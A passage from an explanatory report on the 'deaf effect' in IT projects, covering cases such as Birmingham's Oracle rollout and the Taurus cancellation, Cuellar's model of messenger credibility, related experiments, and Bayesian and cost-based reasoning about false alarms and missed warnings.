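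Birmingham City Council went live with Oracle Fusion despite numerous red flags, according to Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live*. But a red flag can be an unfinished test or a missed date that nobody reports to the decision maker. A clear case of the deaf effect would need a dated warning, a messenger and a decision maker who dismissed the warning. The auditors describe something closer to bad news that people softened or kept to themselves.

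From January 2021, a company called Ameo provided both programme management and assurance, so it was helping to run the programme it was supposed to check. The council commissioned a separate report on how well Ameo and the other suppliers had performed, which might show whether any of them warned the council directly. The findings are not public, and Computer Weekly reported that they are legally privileged.

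Birmingham City Council's original budget was about £19 million. In June 2023, its cabinet believed that another £46 million would fix the urgent problems, according to *Birmingham City Council’s IT chaos as costs soar to £109m*. In 2025, the auditors estimated the cost at £109 million and did not expect a working finance system until 2026 at the earliest. In November 2026, Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* put the cost at £128.1 million. Computing had already reported £171 million, so the totals presumably include different things.

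Oracle's contribution to the council's wider financial crisis is harder to determine. An academic report publicised by the University of Sheffield attributes the crisis mainly to the software, together with cuts in central government funding and rising demand for services.

### Taurus and the chief executive

The London Stock Exchange wanted Taurus to automate settlement, the process of exchanging shares and money after a trade. Helga Drummond, a management researcher at the University of Liverpool, examined the project in *Escalation in Decision-Making* (1996). The Exchange's chief executive told her that he had warned other decision makers that they might have to stop. He described them as powerful but terrified people who did not believe him and "were fighting to find some reason to carry on".

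The chief executive could not blame low rank or being seen as an outsider, as an auditor in his position might have. His seniority did not make the news easier to believe, though it presumably helped him get the Exchange to cancel Taurus in March 1993. Like the auditors' interviews, this account comes only from the person who delivered the bad news.

### What the failures have in common

In the two best-documented cases, Phoenix and HealthCare.gov, managers rarely denied the problem and instead said they had a plan for it. Phoenix would rely on manual workarounds, while HealthCare.gov would have extra monitoring and CMS would fix any remaining problems after launch. This answer is hard for a messenger to challenge because the manager accepts the facts, and the disagreement becomes about whether the plan will work. An overseer could ask who has tested the plan. The department behind Phoenix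 finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before launch and had not tested it.

Timing also made warnings easier to dismiss. Early in the HealthCare.gov project, the deadline "seemed a long way off", as one CMS official put it, so problems looked fixable. By September 2013, officials had made public promises and had only days left. Gartner's report arrived 13 days before Phoenix began paying people. Apart from any reluctance to abandon money already spent, managers can dismiss an early warning as premature and a late one as impractical.

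Different warnings also went to different people. TurningPoint's reports went to technical staff at CMS, while McKinsey's recommendations went to senior officials, and Chao said he did not see them. Each group could know something was wrong without knowing the full extent of the problems. In Canada, the 14 departments had no formal way to take their concerns past the Phoenix executives, and the committee of deputy ministers that heard the reassurances could not formally challenge them.

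### How hindsight limits these cases

Like the interviews with auditors, inquiries start with a failure and look back for warnings, so they don't cover projects where officials ignored warnings without harm. On a large project, investigators will usually find some warnings. When the McKinsey briefings became public, a White House spokesman said that people had raised flags about HealthCare.gov "as would be the case for any IT project this complex". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he may have been right.

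Some of McKinsey's concerns did not come true. The consultants had identified the data hub, which connects federal, state and insurers' databases, as a weak point, but officials said it worked well after the launch. They had also warned of long waits at call centres, but within days of the launch the average wait was down to two minutes. It was easy to pick out the correct predictions after October 2013, but the officials who heard the briefing in April had to consider all of them with no way of knowing which would matter.

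Hindsight is less of a problem for Phoenix, because the Auditor General of Canada judged the decision to launch unreasonable on the information available at the time. Gartner had advised a gradual launch alongside the old system. This would have taken more time and money, but it would have exposed far fewer employees to payroll errors if Gartner's warning was right. The executives therefore had good reason to follow the advice even if they thought the warning was probably wrong.

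## How much does the messenger's credibility matter?

In experiments, people are less willing to go ahead with a troubled software project when the warning comes from someone credible, or from someone whose job includes reporting on the project. People who doubt the messenger tend to see the warning as having little relevance to their decision. But managers at work also ignore credible messengers, as the Phoenix executives ignored the consultancy Gartner.

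### From the messenger to the decision

Cuellar outlined the model behind these experiments in his 2007 summary of his doctoral research. The model starts with the messenger's credibility and role prescription. Credibility is how competent and truthful the decision maker believes the messenger to be. Role prescription is whether reporting on the project is an official part of the messenger's job, as it is for an auditor assigned to the project but not for a colleague from another team who notices a problem.

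A messenger's credibility should increase perceived relevance, which is how much the decision maker thinks the warning matters to the decision. Suppose a tester tells a project leader that a payment system loses transactions under heavy use. A leader who thinks little of the tester may blame a badly designed test and see no reason to delay the launch. A leader who respects the tester is more likely to consider the warning when deciding whether to launch.

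Perceived risk makes a leader who already fears that the project might fail more likely to find a warning relevant, and also more inclined to hold the system back regardless of the warning. Risk propensity, a person's general willingness to take risks, has the opposite effect. Cuellar took these two variables from Sitkin and Weingart's earlier research on risky decisions. He added the decision maker's confidence in their own abilities, which affected both perceived risk and risk propensity.

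In the notation used earlier for path coefficients, the model looks like this:

perceived relevance = *a*₁ × credibility + *a*₂ × role prescription + *a*₃ × perceived risk + everything else

decision to continue = *b*₁ × perceived relevance + *b*₂ × perceived risk + *b*₃ × risk propensity + everything else

The three *a* coefficients should be positive. In the second line, *b*₁ and *b*₂ should be negative, because relevance and risk make people less willing to continue, and *b*₃ should be positive. Credibility affects the decision only through relevance, so its effect is *a*₁ × *b*₁. Perceived risk has a direct effect, *b*₂, and an indirect one, *a*₃ × *b*₁. With invented values of *a*₃ = 0.30, *b*₁ = −0.50 and *b*₂ = −0.20, the total effect of perceived risk would be −0.20 + (0.30 × −0.50) = −0.35.

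A manager who is already worried may listen to a messenger with little credibility, and one who thinks the project is safe may ignore a credible messenger. In his 2009 dissertation, Cuellar found that decision makers tended to dismiss a warning as irrelevant when they both doubted the messenger and saw little risk of failure.

### What the model takes from research on whistle-blowing

Credibility and role prescription come from a theory that the management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli published in 1995 to explain when whistle-blowing is effective, meaning that the wrongdoing stops at least partly because someone reported it. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* explains that the theory's central variables are the credibility and power of the whistle-blower and of the person who receives the complaint. How much these matter can depend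 on support for the whistle-blower or the wrongdoer, the kind of wrongdoing and the kind of organisation. Internal auditors should be fairly effective whistle-blowers because their job gives them authority in some situations.

Cuellar's 2007 model has no separate variable for power. In Near and Miceli's research, power helps partly by protecting the whistle-blower. People without support from top management or their immediate supervisor were much more likely to suffer reprisals, and federal whistle-blowers who suffered retaliation were less likely to be effective. In case 10 of the Dutch interviews, the programme manager threatened to ruin the auditor's career. All eleven Dutch auditors eventually took their concerns to someone more senior, so power may determine the outcome in many cases where credibility was not enough.

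The theory also assumes that the person who receives the complaint is not the wrongdoer. On a software project, the person who hears the warning often runs the project and would have to admit that it is in trouble, so they have more reason to reject the warning than a regulator or a board would. Launching an unfinished system is also not usually misconduct, so managers can continue without feeling that they are covering anything up.

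### What the model takes from research on reasoning

The idea that a messenger influences the decision by affecting how relevant the report seems draws on psychologist Jonathan Evans's *Bias in Human Reasoning* (1989), which describes two stages of reasoning. Fast, unconscious processes pick out the parts of a problem that seem relevant, and slower analytic processes then reason about those parts. If the fast processes leave out something important, careful reasoning later will not make up for it.

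Evans applied this to a well-known card puzzle. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with an A has a 3 on the back. Many choose A and 3. The right answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 3 could. Evans proposed that people pick A and 3 because the rule mentions them. If the rule is instead that a card with an A does *not* have a 3 on the back, people still tend to pick A and 3, which is now correct.

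By the same reasoning, a manager who thinks poorly of a messenger may never weigh the warning. This explanation fits managers who do not hear a warning or ignore it better than it fits managers who overrule one. The CMS officials who overruled the security chief before the launch of HealthCare.gov evidently thought her warning was relevant. They seem to have gone ahead because they believed more testing and monitoring would keep the risk acceptable, so perceived risk explains their decision better than relevance does.

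### The auditor who cried wolf

*The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006) reported the first experiment on the messenger's credibility. Students played a decision maker who receives bad news about a project from an auditor, and the researchers varied the auditor's credibility. According to Sarens and Nuijten, credibility in this experiment combined expertise with how far people could rely on the auditor to tell the truth. The researchers labelled the less credible auditor as someone who tends to "cry wolf".

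Students who found the auditor more credible also found the warning more relevant, and those who found it more relevant were more willing to discontinue the project. These results support the basic chain in the model, but they don't show whether students were reacting to the auditor's lack of expertise or to the suggestion that earlier warnings had been false.

### The bank that wanted to launch

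*Ignoring bad news* (2015), a research review by the consulting firm Deloitte, describes a later experiment in more detail. In it, 105 undergraduates imagined leading an IT project at a regional bank. The development team had reported that a new information system was ready, but one person in the IT department thought it needed more rigorous testing to avoid a disaster. According to Cuellar, management in the scenario was also pressing the project leader to launch. The students had to decide whether to launch the system or hold it for more testing.

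The researchers varied two things about the person giving the warning. The person was either an auditor assigned to evaluate systems and report problems, or the leader of another project, who had no direct responsibility for reporting problems. The person was also either "a well-respected expert in the organization" or "someone not specifically respected or expert in anything". On seven-point scales, students rated how comfortable they were about going ahead, as well as factors such as the relevance of the warning, the risk they saw and their willingness to take risks.

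In *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014), Lee, Cuellar and colleagues report an experiment in which students ignored bad news when the messenger had no official role in reporting it or did not seem credible. Sarens and Nuijten describe the finding about the messenger's role as only partially confirmed, perhaps because the role affected some of the students' ratings more clearly than others.

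On the whole, the students did not take the colleague more seriously than the auditor, although role prescription could have had that effect. An auditor's job is to find problems, so a project leader might expect an auditor to report some on almost any project. A colleague with no duty to speak has less to gain from raising the alarm and might do so only when seriously worried.

The two messengers differed in more than their duties. An auditor usually has training in judging systems and is independent of the project, while the leader of another project may be competing for the same staff and money. The experiment can't show whether students responded to the official duty itself or to their assumptions about the kind of person who has it.

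### Counting the experiments

Cuellar's 2007 summary describes an experiment that varied credibility and role prescription, in which 105 undergraduates were asked whether to release a system or hold it for testing. This is almost certainly the bank experiment that Lee and colleagues, including Cuellar, published seven years later. The dissertation contains three laboratory experiments, probably these two and a replication in several countries. The papers therefore seem to describe three experiments in total, all by the same small group of researchers.

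For the replication, Cuellar planned to use the same story and add cultural questions from GLOBE, an international research project on leadership and culture. He expected students to pay more attention to a messenger with an official role if they came from cultures that put the group first, or from cultures that dislike uncertainty and prefer clear rules. Students from cultures that accept large differences in power would find the warning less relevant, because the managers in the story wanted to launch. He also expected an emphasis on meeting project goals to make the warning seem less relevant, and an emphasis on the future to make it seem more relevant.

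He planned to include the United States, Germany, South Africa, an East Asian country and either a South American or a Middle Eastern one. Sarens and Nuijten report that the experiment ran in the United States, Germany and China and partially confirmed the expected influence of culture. They mention in-group collectivism, which in GLOBE means loyalty to one's family or organisation. The 2007 plan was about institutional collectivism, how far a society's institutions encourage people to act together, so the published result may concern a somewhat different prediction.

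Three countries are also too few to separate the effects of five cultural traits. Cuellar planned to average the students' answers within each country, leaving only three scores for each trait. If students in one country responded more strongly to an official messenger, the cause could be any trait on which that country differed, or something else, such as how its universities recruit students. The replication is more useful for testing whether the experiment can work outside the United States than for explaining why countries differ.

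### How large is the effect?

Neither Cuellar's 2007 summary nor Deloitte's account gives path coefficients, but the size of the bank experiment allows a rough estimate of the smallest statistically significant effect. If the researchers split the 105 students evenly into two groups and compared their average relevance ratings, the difference would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. With a difference that large, about 66% of students who heard from the credible messenger would rate the warning as more relevant than the average student in the other group did.

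The effect on the decision would be smaller. If the coefficient from relevance to willingness to continue is again −0.50, a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in relevance would lower willingness to continue by 0.2 standard deviations. About 58% of the students with the credible messenger would then be less willing to continue than the average student in the other half, compared with 50% if credibility made no difference. That could change some decisions, but most people would probably decide the same way whoever warned them.

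This calculation uses the smallest difference that would count as significant, so the researchers may have found a larger one. But small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Researchers don't report an estimate as a finding when chance makes it too low to reach the significance threshold, so the effects they do report tend to be too high.

Deloitte says that a message's perceived relevance can influence the decision more strongly than the messenger's credibility. Its example is that if someone shouted "Fire!" in a building, most people would leave without waiting for firefighters to confirm it. But the example involves a different message, whereas the experiment varied the messenger. If credibility works through relevance, its effect on the decision will almost always be smaller than that of relevance, just as 0.40 × −0.50 is smaller in size than −0.50. The comparison therefore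 doesn't show that a more alarming message can make up for a messenger's poor credibility.

### Is relevance really the middle step?

The published accounts of the bank experiment differ on the role of perceived risk. In Cuellar's 2007 summary, perceived risk helps determine relevance, so a student who sees more danger in the project finds the warning more relevant. In the 2014 abstract, Lee and colleagues describe a credible messenger as making the project seem more dangerous, which in turn influences the decision. Both accounts are plausible, and both could be true. But students rated both risk and relevance themselves, so it is hard to tell from the ratings which came first.

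The way the researchers measured relevance also doesn't fit Evans's theory. In the theory, people select what is relevant before they are aware of doing so, but the students in the experiments consciously rated how relevant the warning was. A student who had paid no real attention to the warning might still rate it as fairly relevant when asked about it on a questionnaire. The ratings may therefore reflect how students explained their decisions more than what they noticed.

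The Belgian experiment with Mr Johnson from internal audit gives the middle step little support. The researchers measured relevance and perceived risk but left them out of their model to avoid overcomplicating it, and said their measurements confirmed that neither contributed to its logic. This is weak evidence against Cuellar's model, since the experiment was small and varied the messenger's relationship with managers rather than expertise. But it is a reason to be more confident in the messenger's effect than in relevance as the explanation for it.

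### Whose gender made a difference?

According to the abstract of *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, the gender of the person *reporting* the bad news was a key factor in how relevant the message seemed. The abstract does not specify whether participants took men or women more seriously. Sarens and Nuijten describe the same experiment differently, reporting that the *decision maker's* gender, age and experience influenced the deaf effect.

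The abstract of a December 2006 workshop paper, *The Deaf Effect Response to Whistle-Blowing*, is nearly identical to the article's, except that it lists the salience of the message (how much it stands out) instead of the reporter's gender. Cuellar's description of the experiment a year later mentions credibility and relevance but not gender.

The article's abstract is a better guide to its findings than a summary by other researchers ten years later. Sarens and Nuijten may have confused the experiment with the later one, in which the decision maker's gender mattered, or the 2006 experiment may have covered both people's gender. A result that appears in only one version of the research is weak evidence that managers listen more to men or to women.

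The evidence about the decision maker's gender is clearer. In the bank experiment, men were more willing to take risks than women and saw less risk in the project, so they were more likely to ignore the warning. According to Deloitte, women were less likely to ignore it even when the messenger had no official role or little credibility. But researchers can't assign gender at random, so the men and women may have differed in other relevant ways, such as their courses or work experience. The women's caution would not necessarily be an advantage, because someone who holds a system back regardless of who gives the warning will avoid more bad launches but also delay more sound ones.

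### What the experiments meant by "credible"

Each experiment changed several of the messenger's qualities at once:

| Experiment | Favourable description | Unfavourable description | What changed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Expert auditor who tells the truth | Auditor who tends to "cry wolf" | Expertise, truthfulness and past record |
| Bank | Well-respected expert | Person without particular respect or expertise | Expertise and reputation |
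| Belgian insurance company | Trusted partner who helps project teams | Untrusted opponent who embarrasses project owners | Trust, motives and past behaviour |

The bank experiment suggests that the deaf effect does not require a messenger with a bad record. Students discounted a warning from a less credible messenger who was undistinguished but had no reputation for false alarms. Their response seems less reasonable than discounting an auditor who had often been wrong, because an undistinguished member of an IT department can easily notice that nobody has tested a system properly.

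Each kind of doubt about an auditor calls for a different response. A manager who doubts the auditor's competence can ask a specialist to check the finding, and one who doubts the auditor's honesty can ask to see the evidence. If the problem is past false alarms, the manager needs to know how many of the auditor's warnings were false and how many were true. "Cries wolf" is also ambiguous, since it could describe a liar or an honest person who worries too easily.

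Researchers could separate the effects of competence, honesty and past record by varying each one independently in the story. Using two descriptions of each would require eight versions. Dividing the 105 students in the bank experiment among them would leave only about 13 per version, so researchers would need a larger sample to test whether, for example, honesty matters more when the messenger is also competent.

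### From a classroom to a real project

The students in the bank experiment learned about the messenger from a sentence or two. They may have given that description more weight than a manager would, since a manager can also look at test results and talk to other people on the project. The students may even have guessed that the researchers included the description because they expected it to matter. But a manager's opinion of a colleague after ten years of working together is probably much firmer than a student's opinion of a stranger in a story, so it could affect the decision more.

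The choice in the story was also fairly mild, because the students could hold the system for more testing and still launch it later. Their answers are therefore more relevant to launches such as HealthCare.gov and Phoenix than to a project that needs to be cancelled. Cancelling means giving up everything the organisation hoped to gain, and a credible messenger may not be enough to persuade a manager to do that.

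Real managers may ignore a warning even when the messenger has good credentials. Nuijten (2012), in *Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings*, set out to explain why project owners ignore warnings even from credible messengers such as internal auditors. In the Dutch interviews, managers often disputed the credibility of the auditors, who also had role prescription because reporting was part of their job.

The order of events may explain some of this difference. In the experiments, the researchers told participants how credible the messenger was, and participants had no reason to dispute it. At work, managers form their own opinion and can revise it after hearing something they dislike. The manager in case 7 had hoped to benefit from the audit and questioned the auditors' competence only after they raised concerns about his project. If unwelcome warnings often damage a messenger's credibility, interviews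 and surveys will find that managers ignore people they do not believe, even in cases where the disbelief was an excuse. The experiments avoid this problem by fixing credibility in advance, which also means they cannot show how often it happens.

The students also made a single decision and never found out whether the warning was true. A manager who works with the same auditor for several years can see which of the projects the auditor warned about failed and which turned out to be sound, and so doesn't have to rely on someone else to know whether the auditor raises false alarms.

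## How should a messenger's past record change the response to a warning?

A manager should place less trust in a messenger with a poor record, but should usually still check the warning, because a check costs far less than a failed project. How much less depends on what the messenger got wrong. The auditor who tended to "cry wolf" in the 2006 experiment had raised too many alarms, while other messengers report that all is well on projects that later turn out to be in trouble.

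Project reports are probably more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research suggesting that 60% of status reports on high-risk projects contain some bias, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. That research was based on a simulation, the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers.

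### How far to believe a warning

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a warning is true, given the messenger's record. Suppose that 30 of an organisation's 100 projects are in serious trouble. An auditor flags 24 of them (80%) but also wrongly flags 14 of the 70 sound projects (20%). Of the auditor's 38 warnings, 24 are correct, so the chance that a given warning is true is 63%.

If the auditor instead raises false alarms on 60% of the sound projects, there are 42 false alarms. Only 24 of the 66 warnings are then right, or 36%. The general formula is:

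chance of trouble after a warning = (*p* × *h*) / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of all projects that are in trouble, *h* is the share of troubled projects that the messenger flags, and *f* is the share of sound projects that the messenger flags. Before hearing from either auditor, a manager would put the chance of trouble at 30%. A warning from the first auditor roughly doubles that, while one from the second barely raises it.

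The share of an auditor's warnings that prove right also depends on how many projects are in trouble. If 5% were, 17% of the first auditor's warnings would be right, even though the auditor was just as good at telling troubled projects from sound ones. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, make the same point about automatic alarms, which can be wrong most of the time because failures are rare. A manager who looks only at how many warnings came true may blame an auditor for false alarms that are common because few of the company's projects are in trouble.

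An over-optimistic record has a different effect. Imagine a project manager who admits to trouble on only 30% of troubled projects, and on 5% of sound ones:

| Messenger | Troubled projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Chance of trouble after a warning | Chance of trouble after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful auditor | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Alarmist auditor | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
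| Optimistic project manager | 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |

The optimist's warnings deserve more belief than the careful auditor's, because someone who rarely admits to trouble probably has a good reason for doing so. The optimist's record is a reason to doubt their good news. An executive who simply considers both the alarmist and the optimist unreliable will discount the warning that is most likely to be true.

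People seem to treat false alarms and missed warnings as the same kind of error. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, ran an experiment in which 207 people faced a known chance of losing $20 and could pay $5 for protection. Participants also chose how much to pay for a hint about whether the loss was coming, knowing how often the hint would give a false alarm or miss a loss. They offered too much for poor hints and too little for good ones. When the loss was unlikely, they made too little allowance for the cost of false alarms, and when it was likely, too little for the cost of missed losses. The researchers think the best explanation is that participants did not distinguish between the two errors.

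### When a doubtful warning is worth checking

Suppose that a review costs $0.1 million and saves $2 million if the project is in trouble. The review is worth doing when:

chance of trouble × $2 million > $0.1 million

A review is worthwhile whenever the chance of trouble exceeds 5%. After a warning from the alarmist auditor, the chance is 36%, so a review gains about $0.63 million on average. Ignoring the warning would therefore be a mistake, even though the auditor is probably wrong.

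Reviewing all 66 of the alarmist's warnings costs $6.6 million, compared with $3.8 million for the careful auditor's 38. But each set of reviews catches the same 24 troubled projects and saves $48 million.

With costs like these, the manager should review every project, even without a warning. When the careful auditor reports no trouble, the chance of trouble is still 10%, twice the threshold for a review. Reviewing the 62 projects that the auditor did not flag would cost $6.2 million and save $12 million on the six troubled ones.

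The messenger's record matters more when the response is expensive. If pausing a project costs $1 million and would save the same $2 million if the project is in trouble, pausing is worthwhile only when the chance of trouble exceeds 50%. The manager should pause a project on the careful auditor's warning but not on the alarmist's. With the alarmist, it makes more sense to pay for the review first and pause only the projects where it finds a problem.

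These figures assume that a review always finds the trouble and that somebody then deals with it. If that happened only a quarter of the time, the average saving would fall to $0.5 million and the threshold would rise to 20%, which is still well below 36%. The calculation also treats all of an auditor's warnings as equally reliable. If an alarmist auditor attaches failed test results, the manager can judge those results on their merits.

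### What experiments show about false alarms

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) gave students a decision with the same structure. They played managers of a road maintenance company over 60 nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore made sense whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 20%.

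Most of the students also received advice from a computer program. Depending on the group, it recommended salt when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Within each group, some students saw only the temperature forecast and the advice, while others also saw the probability of freezing. The analysis covered 354 students, who rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6:

| Program recommends salt at | Nights with a recommendation to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
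|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

At the 20% threshold, the best advice was a false alarm 64% of the time. When missing a problem is much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, a good adviser should raise many false alarms. A manager who expects most of an auditor's warnings to come true may be asking for an auditor who misses too many problems.

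Students trusted the forecasts only slightly more when the program raised fewer false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their trust, their decisions or how closely they followed the advice. At 40%, students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who had never seen it, perhaps because the program missed most of the freezing nights at that threshold.

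In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), adding the probability helped more. At the 20% threshold, students who saw the probability made better decisions and followed the advice more closely, but the increase in trust was not statistically significant.

In an earlier version of the task, almost 60% of the program's recommendations to salt were false alarms, and students followed its advice for only three nights on average before abandoning it. Three nights is a very short record. Even the careful auditor, whose warnings are right 63% of the time, has a 5% chance of starting with three false alarms in a row, so a company with 20 such auditors should expect one to look useless after three warnings.

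Other experiments used alarms that interrupted people during another task. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested 138 students with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none. Bliss (1993) reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the paper, that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task had modest effects.

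Matching would be an expensive way to handle the alarmist auditor, though it may feel like a fair compromise. A manager who reviewed a random 36% of the 66 warnings would check 24 projects, of which about nine would be in trouble, and would miss 15 other troubled projects. Compared with reviewing all 66, this would save $4.2 million on reviews and lose about $30 million on the projects.

People ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek ran four experiments with 256 participants, in which between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most participants ignored many of them. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort, though the workload from other tasks also made a difference. Manzey and colleagues also cite research in which people responded quickly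 when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowly when only 25% were.

In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave people in the UK a forecast for each of ten imaginary seasons and asked how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, some participants received accurate forecasts, some too many warnings and some too few. They designed the experiment so that about 57% of warnings would be false in the group with too many, compared with 28% in the accurate group.

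Participants who had experienced many false alarms paid less for protection after a warning, but the probability stated in the forecast had a much larger effect. Those who had experienced many missed alarms rightly paid more when there was no warning, and they also paid more when there was one. An executive should treat the optimistic project manager in roughly the same way, although these participants also became less sensitive to the stated probability and risked overspending on unlikely events.

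### What happens outside the laboratory

Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar data on 497 alerts that aircraft might get too close to each other, 47% of which were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true one or respond late. They often acted before the alert went off, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves rather than depending on the alarm. Senior executives rarely have such a direct view of a software project.

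The evidence from tornadoes is more worrying. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The areas may also differ in income, housing or attitudes to risk, so false alarms may not explain all of the extra deaths.

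Other field studies found less harm from false alarms. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite research on hurricanes and tornadoes that found mixed effects or no clear effect. LeClerc cites a 1991 analysis suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again. But Nautilus reports that when an alarm repeatedly went off by mistake in Carnation, Washington, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found "nobody's coming up".

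These results suggest that false alarms reduce trust, but often by less than the phrase "cry wolf" implies. False alarms seem to do less damage when people can check a warning for themselves or know how likely the danger is.

### How distrust can make reports worse

In these experiments, the forecasts and alarms stayed the same however people responded to them, but people who report on projects can change what they report. Keil, Smith and colleagues describe a cycle in which auditors distrust a project team's reports and examine them more closely. The team sees this as unfair or pointless, so it discloses less. The auditors take the missing information as a sign of incompetence or deception, and examine the next report even more closely.

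The researchers studied nine IT projects in one US state government, where an oversight board could stop a project's funding by withdrawing its certification. Over ten months of fieldwork, they conducted 118 interviews with 95 people, including project staff, contractors, users, auditors and board members. In this study, the project teams are the messengers and the auditors receive their reports, whereas in most deaf-effect research the auditor is the messenger.

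One of the nine, Project A, was a public safety system for more than 50,000 users that had already taken five years and cost more than $25 million. The distrust seems to have begun with an earlier project, when the agency's former head of IT built a system without taking it to the board for certification. The board found out just before the system was due to go live, and questioned the new head of IT in public. Staff on Project A believed the board had treated their agency more harshly ever since.

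Project A's managers also had a bad record. They kept promising results in one more month, and a board member called them "the biggest bunch of Pollyannas that I've ever seen". The board eventually withdrew its certification and limited the team to planning.

Even an accurate answer could then make things worse. An auditor asked one of the project managers whether he had a schedule showing which counties would get the system next. The team knew which counties were next but had not set dates. The manager, who did not trust the auditors, simply said no. The head of the agency soon complained that the team didn't even have a schedule.

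Teams on other projects avoided attention. Project C's team delivered its numbered releases on time but quietly removed functions from them. Project D's managers reported unfinished work as complete and moved it into later phases that were too small for the board to oversee. On Project I, a supervisor knew that the training could not finish by the deadline. The monthly reports included the figures that showed this, but he did not mark the problem as a risk, and the auditors did not notice it.

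The study is qualitative and gives no effect sizes for the cycle. Its only statistical test used two auditors' ratings of reports from 33 projects over two months. Their confidence in the reports ranged from 40% to 90%. In the first month, they put a high level of effort into following up 7 of the 13 reports in which they had 60% confidence or less, compared with 3 of the other 20. The link between confidence and effort was statistically significant in both months. This shows that the auditors put more effort into checking reports they doubted, but not that their doubts were justified or that the extra checking made the next report less accurate.

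The study also had no comparison group of projects without auditors. Keil and colleagues found the whole cycle in five of the projects. They say in one place that the other four all showed parts of the cycle, but in another that Project E showed none. Project E was the only one without misreporting. Its staff were angry about the auditors' demands at first, but then met with the auditors and agreed on what the reports should contain.

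The auditors' opinions of the teams were a poor guide to who was hiding things. The auditors gave Project D little attention because they did not know what its managers were doing. On Project F, managers had bought hardware and training with money described as a data purchase, yet one auditor said the managers "didn't try to hide anything from us". A messenger's record includes only discovered mistakes and omissions, so people who conceal problems well can have excellent records.

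If the cycle is real, an executive should respond carefully when an optimistic project manager finally admits to trouble. The admission is very likely to be true, and a public grilling may discourage the manager from making another. Whether a messenger meant to deceive also matters. Keil and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people who behaved badly regained trust by then behaving well consistently, but never fully regained it if they had also deceived someone.

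### Why a warning that worked can look false

Judging a messenger's record requires deciding which past warnings were true. A warning can be true even if the project succeeded, because managers may have listened to it and fixed the problem. Checking only which projects failed would count such a warning as false.

Suppose that managers act on all 38 of the careful auditor's warnings and rescue 18 of the 24 troubled projects, so only six of the flagged projects fail. Anyone who counts failures will conclude that the auditor was right 16% of the time, when the true figure is 63%. The same method would have given the right figure if the managers had ignored every warning and all 24 troubled projects had failed. The more projects managers rescue by acting on an auditor's warnings, the more this method underrates the auditor.

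Managers who believe the 16% figure may stop listening. More of the flagged projects will then fail, and the auditor's apparent record will improve.

We can't tell from the outcome alone whether the auditors' warning in case 9 of the Dutch interviews was a false alarm or helped to prevent a failure. The same is true of McKinsey's concern about the HealthCare.gov data hub.

LeClerc's experiment avoids this problem because salting a road does not change the overnight temperature. Air traffic alerts are harder to score because a controller who responds to an alert may prevent the event it predicted. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports were nuisance alerts, based on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. Wickens and colleagues got their figure of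 47% from radar data. The two studies may have covered different facilities and kinds of traffic, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap. But if researchers count an alert as a nuisance partly because nobody responded to it, they could misclassify a valid alert that the controller ignored.

A fairer method is to score each warning by the state of the project when the messenger gave it. If an auditor warns that a payment system loses transactions and a test at the time confirms it, the warning counts as correct, even if the developers then fix the fault and the launch goes smoothly. If nobody checked, the warning should stay unscored. The organisation also needs to review some projects that the messenger did not flag, to learn how many troubled ones the messenger missed.

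Judging a messenger's record by whether projects failed can also mislead. By that measure, the CMS security chief's warning about HealthCare.gov was correct, although the launch did not fail for the reason she gave.

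## Why do managers dismiss warnings from people they believe competent?

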